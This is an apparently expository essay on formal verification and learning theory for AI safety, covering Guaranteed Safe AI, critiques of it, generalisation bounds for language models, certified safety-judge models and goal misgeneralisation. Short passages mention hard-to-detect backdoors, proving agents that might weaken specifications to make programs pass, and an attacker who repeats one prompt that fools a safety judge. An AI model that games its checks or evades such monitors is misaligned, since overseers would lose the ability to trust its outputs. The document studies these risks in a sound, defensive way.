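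Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models starts with having none and rises through trained black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts to models proved to be sound abstractions of physics. The top level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three count as strong, and the lowest of these must bound how much of the input space remains unexplored.

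Verification can still depend on learning through the world model. Engineers can model an aircraft's surroundings by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for human users, economies or ecosystems, where machine learning would have to produce the model. Many learned models make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. Bayesian induction avoids this in theory by assigning a probability to every candidate model given the data. The exact calculation is usually intractable, though, and one proposed approximation trains large neural networks to estimate the probabilities. The guarantee about the network being verified then depends on what another network has learned.

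*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and discovers a shortcut. The robot's learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data also use it. A verifier that relied on this prediction would approve the route. Delgrange wants verifiers to mark such routes as uncertified, and notes that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, neither of which holds once the robot changes its behaviour.

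A world model can also allow for ignorance by including a set of possibilities, with the verifier checking every one. Suppose κ could be anything up to 1.2. The dosing rule f(c) = (1 − c)/1.2 keeps all those patients at or below the ceiling but gives everyone smaller doses. A patient with κ = 1.5 still reaches 1.25 after the first dose. Widening the set protects more patients but eventually makes the model useless. If a model of traffic lets other drivers do anything, no self-driving car can be verified as safe, because someone could always ram it.

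Specifications can also be learned, which makes the ambiguity even harder to remove. In reward learning, an algorithm infers what people want from data about their behaviour. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most data sources fail to identify a unique reward function, even with infinite data. Suppose a clinician can choose a dose of 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks 0.5. A reward function that ranks 0.5 first fits these choices whether it ranks 0 above 1 or 1 above 0. The choices therefore can't determine which dose the clinician would prefer if 0.5 were unavailable.

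### Checking outputs and replacing the network

For some tasks, a verifier can check an AI model's output without examining the model. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs consensus protocols, the rules by which several computers keep a shared record consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail. The agent writes each protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tries to prove safety properties that experts set beforehand. A successful proof covers every order of events that the formal model allows, which testing cannot do. Writing such models and proofs by hand often takes several person-months.

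The compiler analogy works best here, because the proof is equally good whichever model wrote it. But specifying the properties and definitions also takes human labour, which developers are tempted to automate. *MAGS* (2026) describes AI agents that write programs and prove them free of faults such as out-of-bounds memory access. The agents start from a small foundation written by people, then generate definitions of what each programming command does. The proofs are only as reliable as these model-written definitions. The developers freeze the definitions before the proofs begin, so that the proving agents can't weaken them to make a program pass. They also require known safe programs to verify and known unsafe ones to fail, and they audit a random 20% of the definitions by hand. If k definitions are wrong in ways the test programs don't reveal, the audit misses all of them with probability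 about 0.8ᵏ, which is 80% for one faulty definition and 11% for ten.

It is also hard to prove that a program won't cause harm outside itself. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter asks how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet through a series of harmless-looking requests. The proof would need to describe every way the rest of the world can break. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, wants infrastructure to refuse any request from an AI that doesn't come with a proof that it obeys the rules. The AI would then have to find the proofs, but people would still have to write the rules. Software security is probably the most promising place to start, because programs have exact meanings. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who thought most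 of the proposal premature still saw value there.

A more radical step is to replace the network altogether. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, lists distilling learned algorithms into formally verified code as a priority. Researchers would find the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and deploy that instead. For the dosing neuron, the program is one line that returns 1 − x if x is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Only the program has to meet the specification, so nobody has to prove that it matches the network.

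The Singapore Consensus contrasts steering a rocket with recognising one's mother. Rocket flight follows short equations, so a network that learned to steer might contain an algorithm that an engineer could write as code. Recognising a face may depend on thousands of small regularities with no short summary, in which case the code would be about as hard to verify as the network. Distilling a network into verifiable code therefore depends on whether training finds compact algorithms and whether anyone can locate them in the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the idea, but acknowledges that such techniques cannot yet provide strong assurance about frontier systems.

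### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the whole programme fails at the world model, because proofs are about symbols and the physical world matches our symbols only roughly. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered bugs in the code, not the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80% of the risk.

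One of Dickson's main examples is a proof that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful. Such a proof would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, possibly over years, because a virus can take that long to do its damage. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple one. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting conditions. A map of roughly a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take over a million petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs but not, in the near term, with modelling and measurement. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes.

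Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than the paper makes. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower property than never causing harm. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that a safety specification can itself include probabilities, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate. On starting conditions, Dalrymple and colleagues agree in a footnote that one cannot tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to infer from data.

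Omohundro's reply is more ambitious. He holds that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that proofs don't have to simulate everything. A frictionless weight on a spring obeys

m d²x/dt² = −kx

and its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This short argument covers all future time, while a simulation covers only the period that someone runs it for. Another commenter doubted that complex systems built from neural networks allow any such simplification. Omohundro agreed that their detailed behaviour is hard to predict, but thought that people could still impose constraints and prove that the systems stay within them.

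He also gives the example of bridges. Engineers have precise rules for safe bridges and know when those rules work, so an AI could design a bridge and supply a proof in Lean that the design follows them. This example supports the case for a theory of learning better than the case for doing without one. The proof shows only that the design follows the rules, and the rules are reliable because engineers developed and tested a theory of structures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with a failure rate below 0.4% per decade after the theory improved. Nobody has comparable design rules for training neural networks.

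In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather see the effort go into analysing specific threats directly. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do in response to an AI. A model that allows people to do anything would be sound, but it could not be used to prove any chatbot safe.

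These objections are strong for systems that deal with people but weak for login systems and consensus protocols. A theory of learning would answer only some of them. It could help show when a learned world model is reliable, but it would not provide the missing knowledge of biology or reveal the state of a patient's cells.

### Six requirements for a theory of learning

Where verification does involve learning, a theory of learning could be useful in some ways but not in others. The requirements below distinguish these cases, and UK AISI's agenda lists open problems under each of them.

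- Selection: does the theory predict which of the functions that fit the data training will return? The function max(0, 1 − x + 8x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)) fits all three clinicians' decisions as exactly as max(0, 1 − x) does. At concentration 0.25, however, it gives a dose of 1.125 instead of 0.75, which takes a patient with κ = 1 to 1.375.

- Shift: does the theory limit errors on inputs from outside the training distribution? Suppose a network errs on 1% of adult patients, and a tenth of the patients on a new ward are of a kind it never trained on. Its error rate there could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%, depending entirely on what it does with the new group.

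- Rare failures: does the theory limit failures too infrequent for testing to reveal? If a car drives a million miles without a failure, we can conclude that its failure rate is below one in a million miles with only about 63% confidence. Reaching 95% takes three million miles, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion. Testing is even less help against a deliberate backdoor, which can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

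- Structure: does the theory identify quantities inside the network that match the terms of the specification, with a known error? A proof of honesty needs something in the weights to play the part of B(q), the answer that the network believes. A measurement that agreed with B only on the questions researchers had tried would not be enough.

- Optimisation: does the theory show how close training comes to the optimum that a proof assumes? A theorem about the best setting of the dosing neuron says nothing about a run that starts at w = 0 and b = −1, where the loss stays at 0.417 forever. UK AISI raises the same problem for safety arguments based on debate between AI systems, which hold only if training converges well enough.

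- Computability: can someone calculate the theory's constants for a real network and get an informative number? A bound of C·e^(−cn) fails this test if C and c depend on an unknown distribution. UK AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, in place of theorems about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and that no computer can carry out.

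Few specifications need all six. The table lists what a theory of learning would have to contribute to each. Computability matters wherever the theory has to produce a number.

| Specification | Requirements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A finished classifier keeps its label under small changes to one image | None | The weights determine the answer, though knowledge of structure may shorten the search |
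| A finished controller stays below a ceiling in a hand-written world model | None | As above, and any errors in the world model are a separate problem |
| A network not yet trained will err on under 1% of inputs from the training distribution | Selection, optimisation, computability | There are no weights to test yet |
| A finished network errs on fewer than one in a billion inputs from that distribution | Rare failures, computability | Testing would take billions of examples |
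| A system is safe according to a learned world model | Selection, shift, rare failures, computability | The world model may be wrong wherever it lacks data |
| A finished language model always answers honestly | Structure | The specification refers to the model's beliefs |
| A training method always produces honest models | All six | The claim covers future weights, new inputs and internal beliefs |

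The entries also depend on the kind of evidence available. A worst-case proof of honesty over every possible question would cover unfamiliar questions and rare failures, so its row lists only structure. If researchers could identify the model's beliefs but had to rely on a sample of questions, the row would also list shift, rare failures and computability.

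## Generalisation bounds and what they certify

The guarantee that learning theorists have studied longest is a limit on how often a trained model errs on new inputs from its training distribution. A generalisation bound has the form

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + gap

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample. Here h is the function that training returned, R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples, and R(h), the risk, is its expected loss on a fresh example. Developers can measure R̂(h), so the difficulty lies in the gap. A bound on an error rate is vacuous once it reaches 1, because no model can be wrong more than all the time.

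### The bound for a finite class

Take a single function that someone fixed before seeing the data, with losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent quantities falls far from its expectation:

Pr( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For 1,000 examples and a gap of 5 percentage points, the right side is about 0.7%.

This inequality does not apply directly to a trained function, because training picked that function for doing well on these same examples. Suppose 1,000 functions each guess yes or no at random on ten examples. Each function has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is 62%. A learner that picked the best function would often return one with no errors on the ten examples and a true error rate of 50%.

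The union bound corrects for the choice. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the class H contains |H| functions, the probability that any of them has a gap of t or more is therefore at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The inequality holds for every function in H at once, so it covers whichever function training returns. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 7 percentage points. The earlier calculation with the same numbers gave 1%, but it assumed that the returned function fits every example.

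A computer stores weights with finite precision, so every real network belongs to a finite class. A billion weights of 16 bits each have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With a million examples, the bound on the gap is about 74, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. With 10¹² examples, the bound is about 0.07, or seven percentage points.

The second figure does not apply to language models trained on trillions of tokens, because Hoeffding's inequality needs independent examples and neighbouring tokens in a text depend heavily on each other. Whole documents are closer to independent. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 10¹² tokens make only a billion documents, and the gap rises to about 2.4. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern language models have hundreds of times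 more parameters than training documents.

The loss is also unbounded, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed range. Language models train on −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is 13.8 nats when p is one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The usual remedy is to mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10% uniform guessing, the loss can never exceed ln(500,000), about 13.1 nats. The gap grows in proportion to the range, so even with independent tokens, a gap of 0.07 for a loss between 0 and 1 would become about 0.9 nats.

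### Capacity and random labels

The number of weight settings overstates the size of a class, since many settings give the same function. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead measures capacity by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. On a line, the rule "positive if wx + b > 0" can give two points any of the four labellings. It can't label three points positive, negative, positive in order, so its VC dimension is 2, although it has infinitely many settings. The VC dimension d roughly replaces ln|H| in the bound, and the gap is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so this substitution helps little.

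Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs. It assigns each input xᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1 and asks how well the best function in the class can match these labels:

Rad = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A single fixed function has a Rademacher complexity of 0, and a class that can fit any labelling has a complexity of 1. For classifiers, the gap between true and training error is at most about this complexity, plus a small term that depends on δ, the allowed probability that the bound fails. A complexity of 1 therefore makes the bound vacuous.

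Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) ran a very similar test on real networks in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with one of the ten classes chosen at random. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on these labels, but scored about 10% on test images, the same as guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, without the usual measures against overfitting, it again reached 100% in training but scored about 86% on test images.

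The gap was therefore about 90 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. The architecture, the number of examples and the training algorithm were the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on these must allow a gap of 90 points and can't explain why the gap on real labels was 14. The explanation has to involve the labels and the function that training found to fit them. The capacity bounds are still true theorems. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

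### The argument against uniform convergence

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that the gap is small for every function in the class at once. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed that uniform convergence can fail even when the class is restricted to the functions that training tends to return. A simplified version of their linear example uses 1,000 training examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. Each input consists of one useful number, equal to ay for a small constant a, and a million random numbers that are unrelated to the label and whose squares add up to about 1.

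The learner multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. If a is chosen so that 1,000a² = 0.5, the useful number contributes 0.5 towards the correct answer on a fresh example. The noise contributes only about 0.03 in either direction, because the products of unrelated random numbers nearly cancel when added up, so the classifier almost never errs.

If we flip the sign of all the noise in the training set, the useful number still contributes 0.5, but the weights contain a copy of each example's own noise, which now contributes −1. The total is about −0.5, so the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. Yet the flipped set was exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds for all the functions that training tends to return, on nearly all samples, must therefore allow a gap of almost 1, even though the true error is almost 0. Nagarajan and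 Kolter found the same effect in a wide ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the learned function. In the example, the stand-in sets all the noise weights to zero and depends only on the useful number, so flipping the noise does not affect it. It is just as accurate as the learned function on fresh inputs. One must then show separately that the two functions have similar risk.

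In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) instead proposed requiring the gap to be small only for functions that fit the sample perfectly. The classifier above gets the whole flipped set wrong, so the requirement does not apply to it on that set. They proved that this weaker requirement is enough to explain generalisation in one linear regression problem.

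In the example, the error on the sample is also far above the true error. This gap is harmless for a safety certificate, which needs only an upper limit on the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter's result is therefore a strong objection to one style of proof, but it doesn't rule out useful bounds.

### Counting bits instead of weights

The finite-class bound gives every function an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares need not be equal. Suppose someone fixes a prior P(h) before seeing the data and lets each function fail with probability at most δP(h). The shares still add up to at most δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

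gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If P(h) = 1/|H| for every function, this is the earlier bound. Otherwise, the bound on the gap is smaller for functions with a higher prior probability. The prior doesn't have to be correct, but it must not depend on the training sample.

Compression supplies a convenient prior. The procedure is:

1. Before training, fix a decoder that turns strings of bits into networks, such that no valid string is the beginning of another.
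2. Train a network and compress it into a string of L(h) bits.
3. Decode the string and measure the training loss of the network that comes out.
4. Set P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), so that ln(1/P(h)) = L(h) ln 2, and calculate the gap.

Kraft's inequality guarantees that these prior probabilities add up to at most 1. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a gap of at most five percentage points only if the string is no longer than about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The raw weights of the billion-parameter network take up two gigabytes.

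Unlike capacity, compressed length distinguishes real labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A function that fits them all almost certainly has no shorter code, since such a code would compress random data. With n = 50,000, the formula gives a gap of 1.07 for this length, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A function that fits the real labels may have a much shorter code.

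PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. The prior P is now a distribution fixed in advance, and Q, the posterior, is one chosen after training. If the system draws a new network from Q for each prediction, its risk satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. When Q is concentrated on a single network h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the same as the compression bound.

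Spreading Q out makes the divergence smaller. Suppose one weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has the same mean and standard deviation σ. The divergence is ln(1/σ) + σ²/2 − 1/2. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to within 0.001, we set σ to 0.001 and the divergence is 6.4 nats. If an accuracy of 0.1 is enough, σ can be 0.1 and the divergence falls to 1.8 nats. If the network works with any typical value from the prior, σ can be 1 and the divergence is zero. A network that keeps working when its weights are noisy can therefore have a small gap, however many weights it has.

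### Bounds for real networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the noise on every weight to make a PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate as small as possible. For a network with about 470,000 weights, the bound was 16%, while the measured error on test digits was about 3%. With random labels, the same method gave a vacuous bound.

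Lotfi and colleagues (2024) published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models several years later, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each whole document as one example and smoothed the models' predictions by mixing them with uniform guessing. According to Finzi and colleagues, the method required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced their performance.

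Later work by Lotfi and colleagues counts tokens instead. At each position in the training text, the bound compares the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. Given that preceding text, the difference averages zero, so the bound can use inequalities for martingales, which don't require independence. A trillion tokens then count as a trillion observations. However, the guarantee is narrower, covering new continuations of the passages in the training text but not new documents.

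Finzi and colleagues improved the token-level bound by taking account of how much the loss varies. Their limit on the gap is

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where C is essentially the compressed size of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures the variation of the loss. The term √(2C) is the cost of smoothing. The last term is the loss added by quantisation, which means rounding the weights to a few bits each. With 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000, typical values give a total gap of about 1.8 nats per token.

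If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound is 3.8, well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. So the certificate is informative, but the performance it guarantees is that of a much worse model than the one the developers have. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the open Pythia models, except the largest, with 12 billion parameters, which did not quantise properly. Both the bound and the training loss improved with model size.

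Most of the gap comes from the length of the code, which still grows with the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. At each step, a student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using a known random seed. A teacher model trained on real data selects one candidate, and the student trains on it. The code records only the teacher's selections. Anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the process and recover the student.

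The number of bits depends on how much the two models disagree, and is close to zero when they agree. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the student gives each a probability of 50% while the teacher gives them 75% and 25%. Recording the token itself takes one bit under the student's predictions. Recording the selection takes about 0.19 bits on average, if the models handle enough tokens at once to make the overhead negligible.

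For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter. Reducing it from four bits per parameter to one cuts C ln V + √(2C) in the formula above from about 2.0 nats to 0.64. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for language models of up to a billion parameters. In a smaller experiment, they trained models on two billion characters of web text, with each character as a token. The bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, compared with 4.56 for uniform guessing. With 20 characters per parameter, the certified gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats.

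These bounds apply to the student, not to an ordinary model trained directly on the data. Writing out the code would take time exponential in the disagreement between the models, so Qiu and colleagues only estimate its length. The estimate uses about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The proof requires only that a short code exists. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a related method to derive bounds on test error from how far the losses during training exceed the final loss.

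Another approach counts the internal features a model uses instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts roughly 24,000 features for GPT-2 Small and 16,000 for Google's Gemma-2B. For GPT-2 Small the bound is 14.84 bits per token, slightly below the 15.62 of uniform guessing and about twice the measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B the bound is 13.60 bits, against a measured loss of 6.43. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small becomes vacuous.

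### Certifying a small change to a large model

Bounds are much tighter when a model learns little from the sample. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the generalisation gap from choosing a prompt rather than training weights. There are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so ln|H| is only about 207. The plain finite-class bound limits the gap to about 10 percentage points with 10,000 examples but is vacuous with 100, so the paper uses more informative priors for small samples.

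*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) is the application closest to AI safety. A judge is a language model that decides whether another model's response is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four safety datasets. Their most compact method freezes all the original weights and learns as little as one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, storing each number in 2 bits and adding a shared 16-bit scale takes 80 bits. The eight billion frozen weights count as part of the decoder, so they don't add to that total.

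On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 labelled examples, the compact judges' certified error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%. LoRA, the most common method of adapting large models, needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and its bounds were vacuous. The compact judges' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. For an 80-bit change and this many examples, the complexity term adds only about one percentage point. Most of the certified error therefore comes from mistakes the judges already make on their training data, so a better theorem would hardly reduce it.

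The frozen weights can be left out of the bound's complexity term only if they do not depend on the certification sample. If a judge was already trained on a public dataset, its original weights cannot be left out when it is certified on the same data.

### What a bound certifies

For a finished model, a test set usually gives a better certificate. Nobody used the test examples to choose the function, so |H| is 1, and 10,000 of them give a gap of 1.2 percentage points whatever the size of the network. Lamb and colleagues argue that their method suits small datasets, because it uses every example for both training and certification. On their smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, the square-root formula gives a gap of about 19 percentage points for an 80-bit change, while holding out 200 examples would give a gap of under 9. Their own formula is tighter when the training error is low, but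 the comparison still suggests that these bounds are mainly useful for explaining generalisation.

Of the six requirements, generalisation bounds now meet computability, at least for some models with several billion parameters. Optimisation is not an obstacle, because the bounds use the training loss the run reached and assume nothing about how training found the weights. The bounds do not meet the selection requirement, because one can measure how far a network compresses only after training it. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why trained models contain so little information. The choice among functions that fit the data belongs to the study of inductive bias.

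These bounds are still far too loose to rule out rare failures. A certified error rate of 2% allows 20 million errors in a billion queries. Even if a judge with an 80-bit change made no mistakes on BeaverTails, the bound would allow an error rate of about 0.024%, or 240,000 errors in a billion queries.

A certificate doesn't identify which inputs fail, either. If 1% of the responses a judge sees in use are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 1%. It would pass a 2% requirement while missing every harmful response. Developers could certify the error rate on harmful responses separately, but then only the harmful examples count towards n.

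The bound cannot meet the shift requirement, because it covers only one distribution. Lamb and colleagues say that their certificates no longer hold if anyone changes the model that the judge monitors, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of user prompts. If the sample includes attacks, the guarantee covers attacks only when they arrive with the same frequency. An attacker who finds one prompt that fools the judge can send it every time, and the error rate on those queries is 100%. Guarantees for data that change over time need a framework based on regret.

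The bound also covers only what the loss measures. Lamb and colleagues assume a correct label for every response. If the labellers consistently mark a certain kind of dangerous advice as safe, a judge that copies their mistake has zero loss on that advice. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, so repeating a popular falsehood can lower the loss. Generalisation bounds also provide no way to find a model's beliefs in its weights, so they do not meet the structure requirement.

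## Inductive bias and behaviour outside the training data

Generalisation bounds take the function that training returns as given. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure return that function rather than another that fits the data equally well. The choice matters most on inputs unlike the training examples. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the standard example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, it became clear that the agent had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin.

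A toy version needs only two input numbers. The first is always 1. The second is s if the coin lies to the agent's right and −s if it lies to the left, where s is a positive constant that the programmer chose. The agent moves right if its output is positive and left if it is negative. Consider two functions:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

g(x₁, x₂) = x₂/s

An agent that uses f always moves right, and one that uses g moves towards the coin. During training the coin is always on the right, so every input is (1, s) and both functions output 1. Both therefore have a true error rate of zero on the training distribution, and no generalisation bound or held-out test set from that distribution can distinguish them. If the coin is later placed on either side at random, f is wrong half the time and g is never wrong.

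### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is an exact statement of how little the data can settle alone. In the version that Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give, there are finitely many inputs and k possible labels, and the true function is a uniform random draw from all functions between them. Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error rate on inputs outside its training set:

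1 − 1/k

If the function that assigns yes-or-no labels is drawn uniformly at random from all such functions, a learner's expected accuracy on unseen inputs is 50%, the same as guessing. Under a uniform draw, the labels of some inputs carry no information about the label of another, so both labels of an unseen input stay equally likely however much training data there is. With four inputs, for example, there are 16 possible functions. Three known labels rule out all but two, which give the fourth input different labels.

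Lattimore and Hutter dispute the common claim that the theorem proves no general-purpose learning algorithm can exist, because that claim depends on the uniform draw. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform draw over sequences of colours makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow. They favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the function's labels. A uniform draw almost never produces such functions. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of n yes-or-no labels, each n bits long, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one list in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

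The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about which functions are likely, but not that each problem needs its own. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. This may well be true of most problems, but it would not prevent the coin agent from walking the wrong way.

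### What gradient descent selects in simple models

For some models, theorems identify exactly which function training selects. In linear regression with more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Each gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights always are too. Any other perfect fit adds a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which increases the norm without changing the training outputs.

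A linear coin agent, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, fits its data whenever w₁ + sw₂ = 1. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction (1, s) and stops at

w = (1, s)/(1 + s²)

When the coin is on the left, the input is (1, −s) and the output is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). For s = 0.5 the output is 0.6, and the agent walks away from the coin. For s = 2 it is −0.6, and the agent walks towards it. The training data contain the same information in both cases, so the programmer's choice of units determines what the agent does. The agent's behaviour also depends on the initial weights. If training starts at w = (0, 1/s), the weights already fit the data and never change, and the agent always walks towards the coin.

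Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever, but Soudry and colleagues proved that their direction converges. They assume a linear classifier, data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small enough learning rate. From any starting point, w/‖w‖ then converges to the direction of the solution to this problem:

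minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

The solution is the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The exponential tail leads to this solution because it makes the nearest examples dominate the gradient as the weights grow. An example with z = 10 contributes about e², or 7, times as much to the gradient as one with z = 12. Once the weights have doubled, the values are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Convergence is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the limit shrinks like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the distance that remains after a million steps takes about a trillion steps.

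For the coin agent, the maximum-margin direction is again (1, s), and training now leads to it from every starting point. More generally, Levine states that for linear agents trained on this loss, the encoding of the input, not the initialisation, determines which of the two behaviours the agent learns.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters θ by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li divided the smallest margin on the training set by ‖θ‖^L and proved that a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. For ReLU networks, the proof covers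 gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The conclusion is weaker than in the linear case. Every limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the margin problem, but like zero slope for an ordinary function, these conditions can hold at a point that is not an optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that even in ReLU networks of depth two, the limit may not be a local optimum of the margin problem. So for these networks the theorem restricts the possible limiting directions but does not determine which one occurs.

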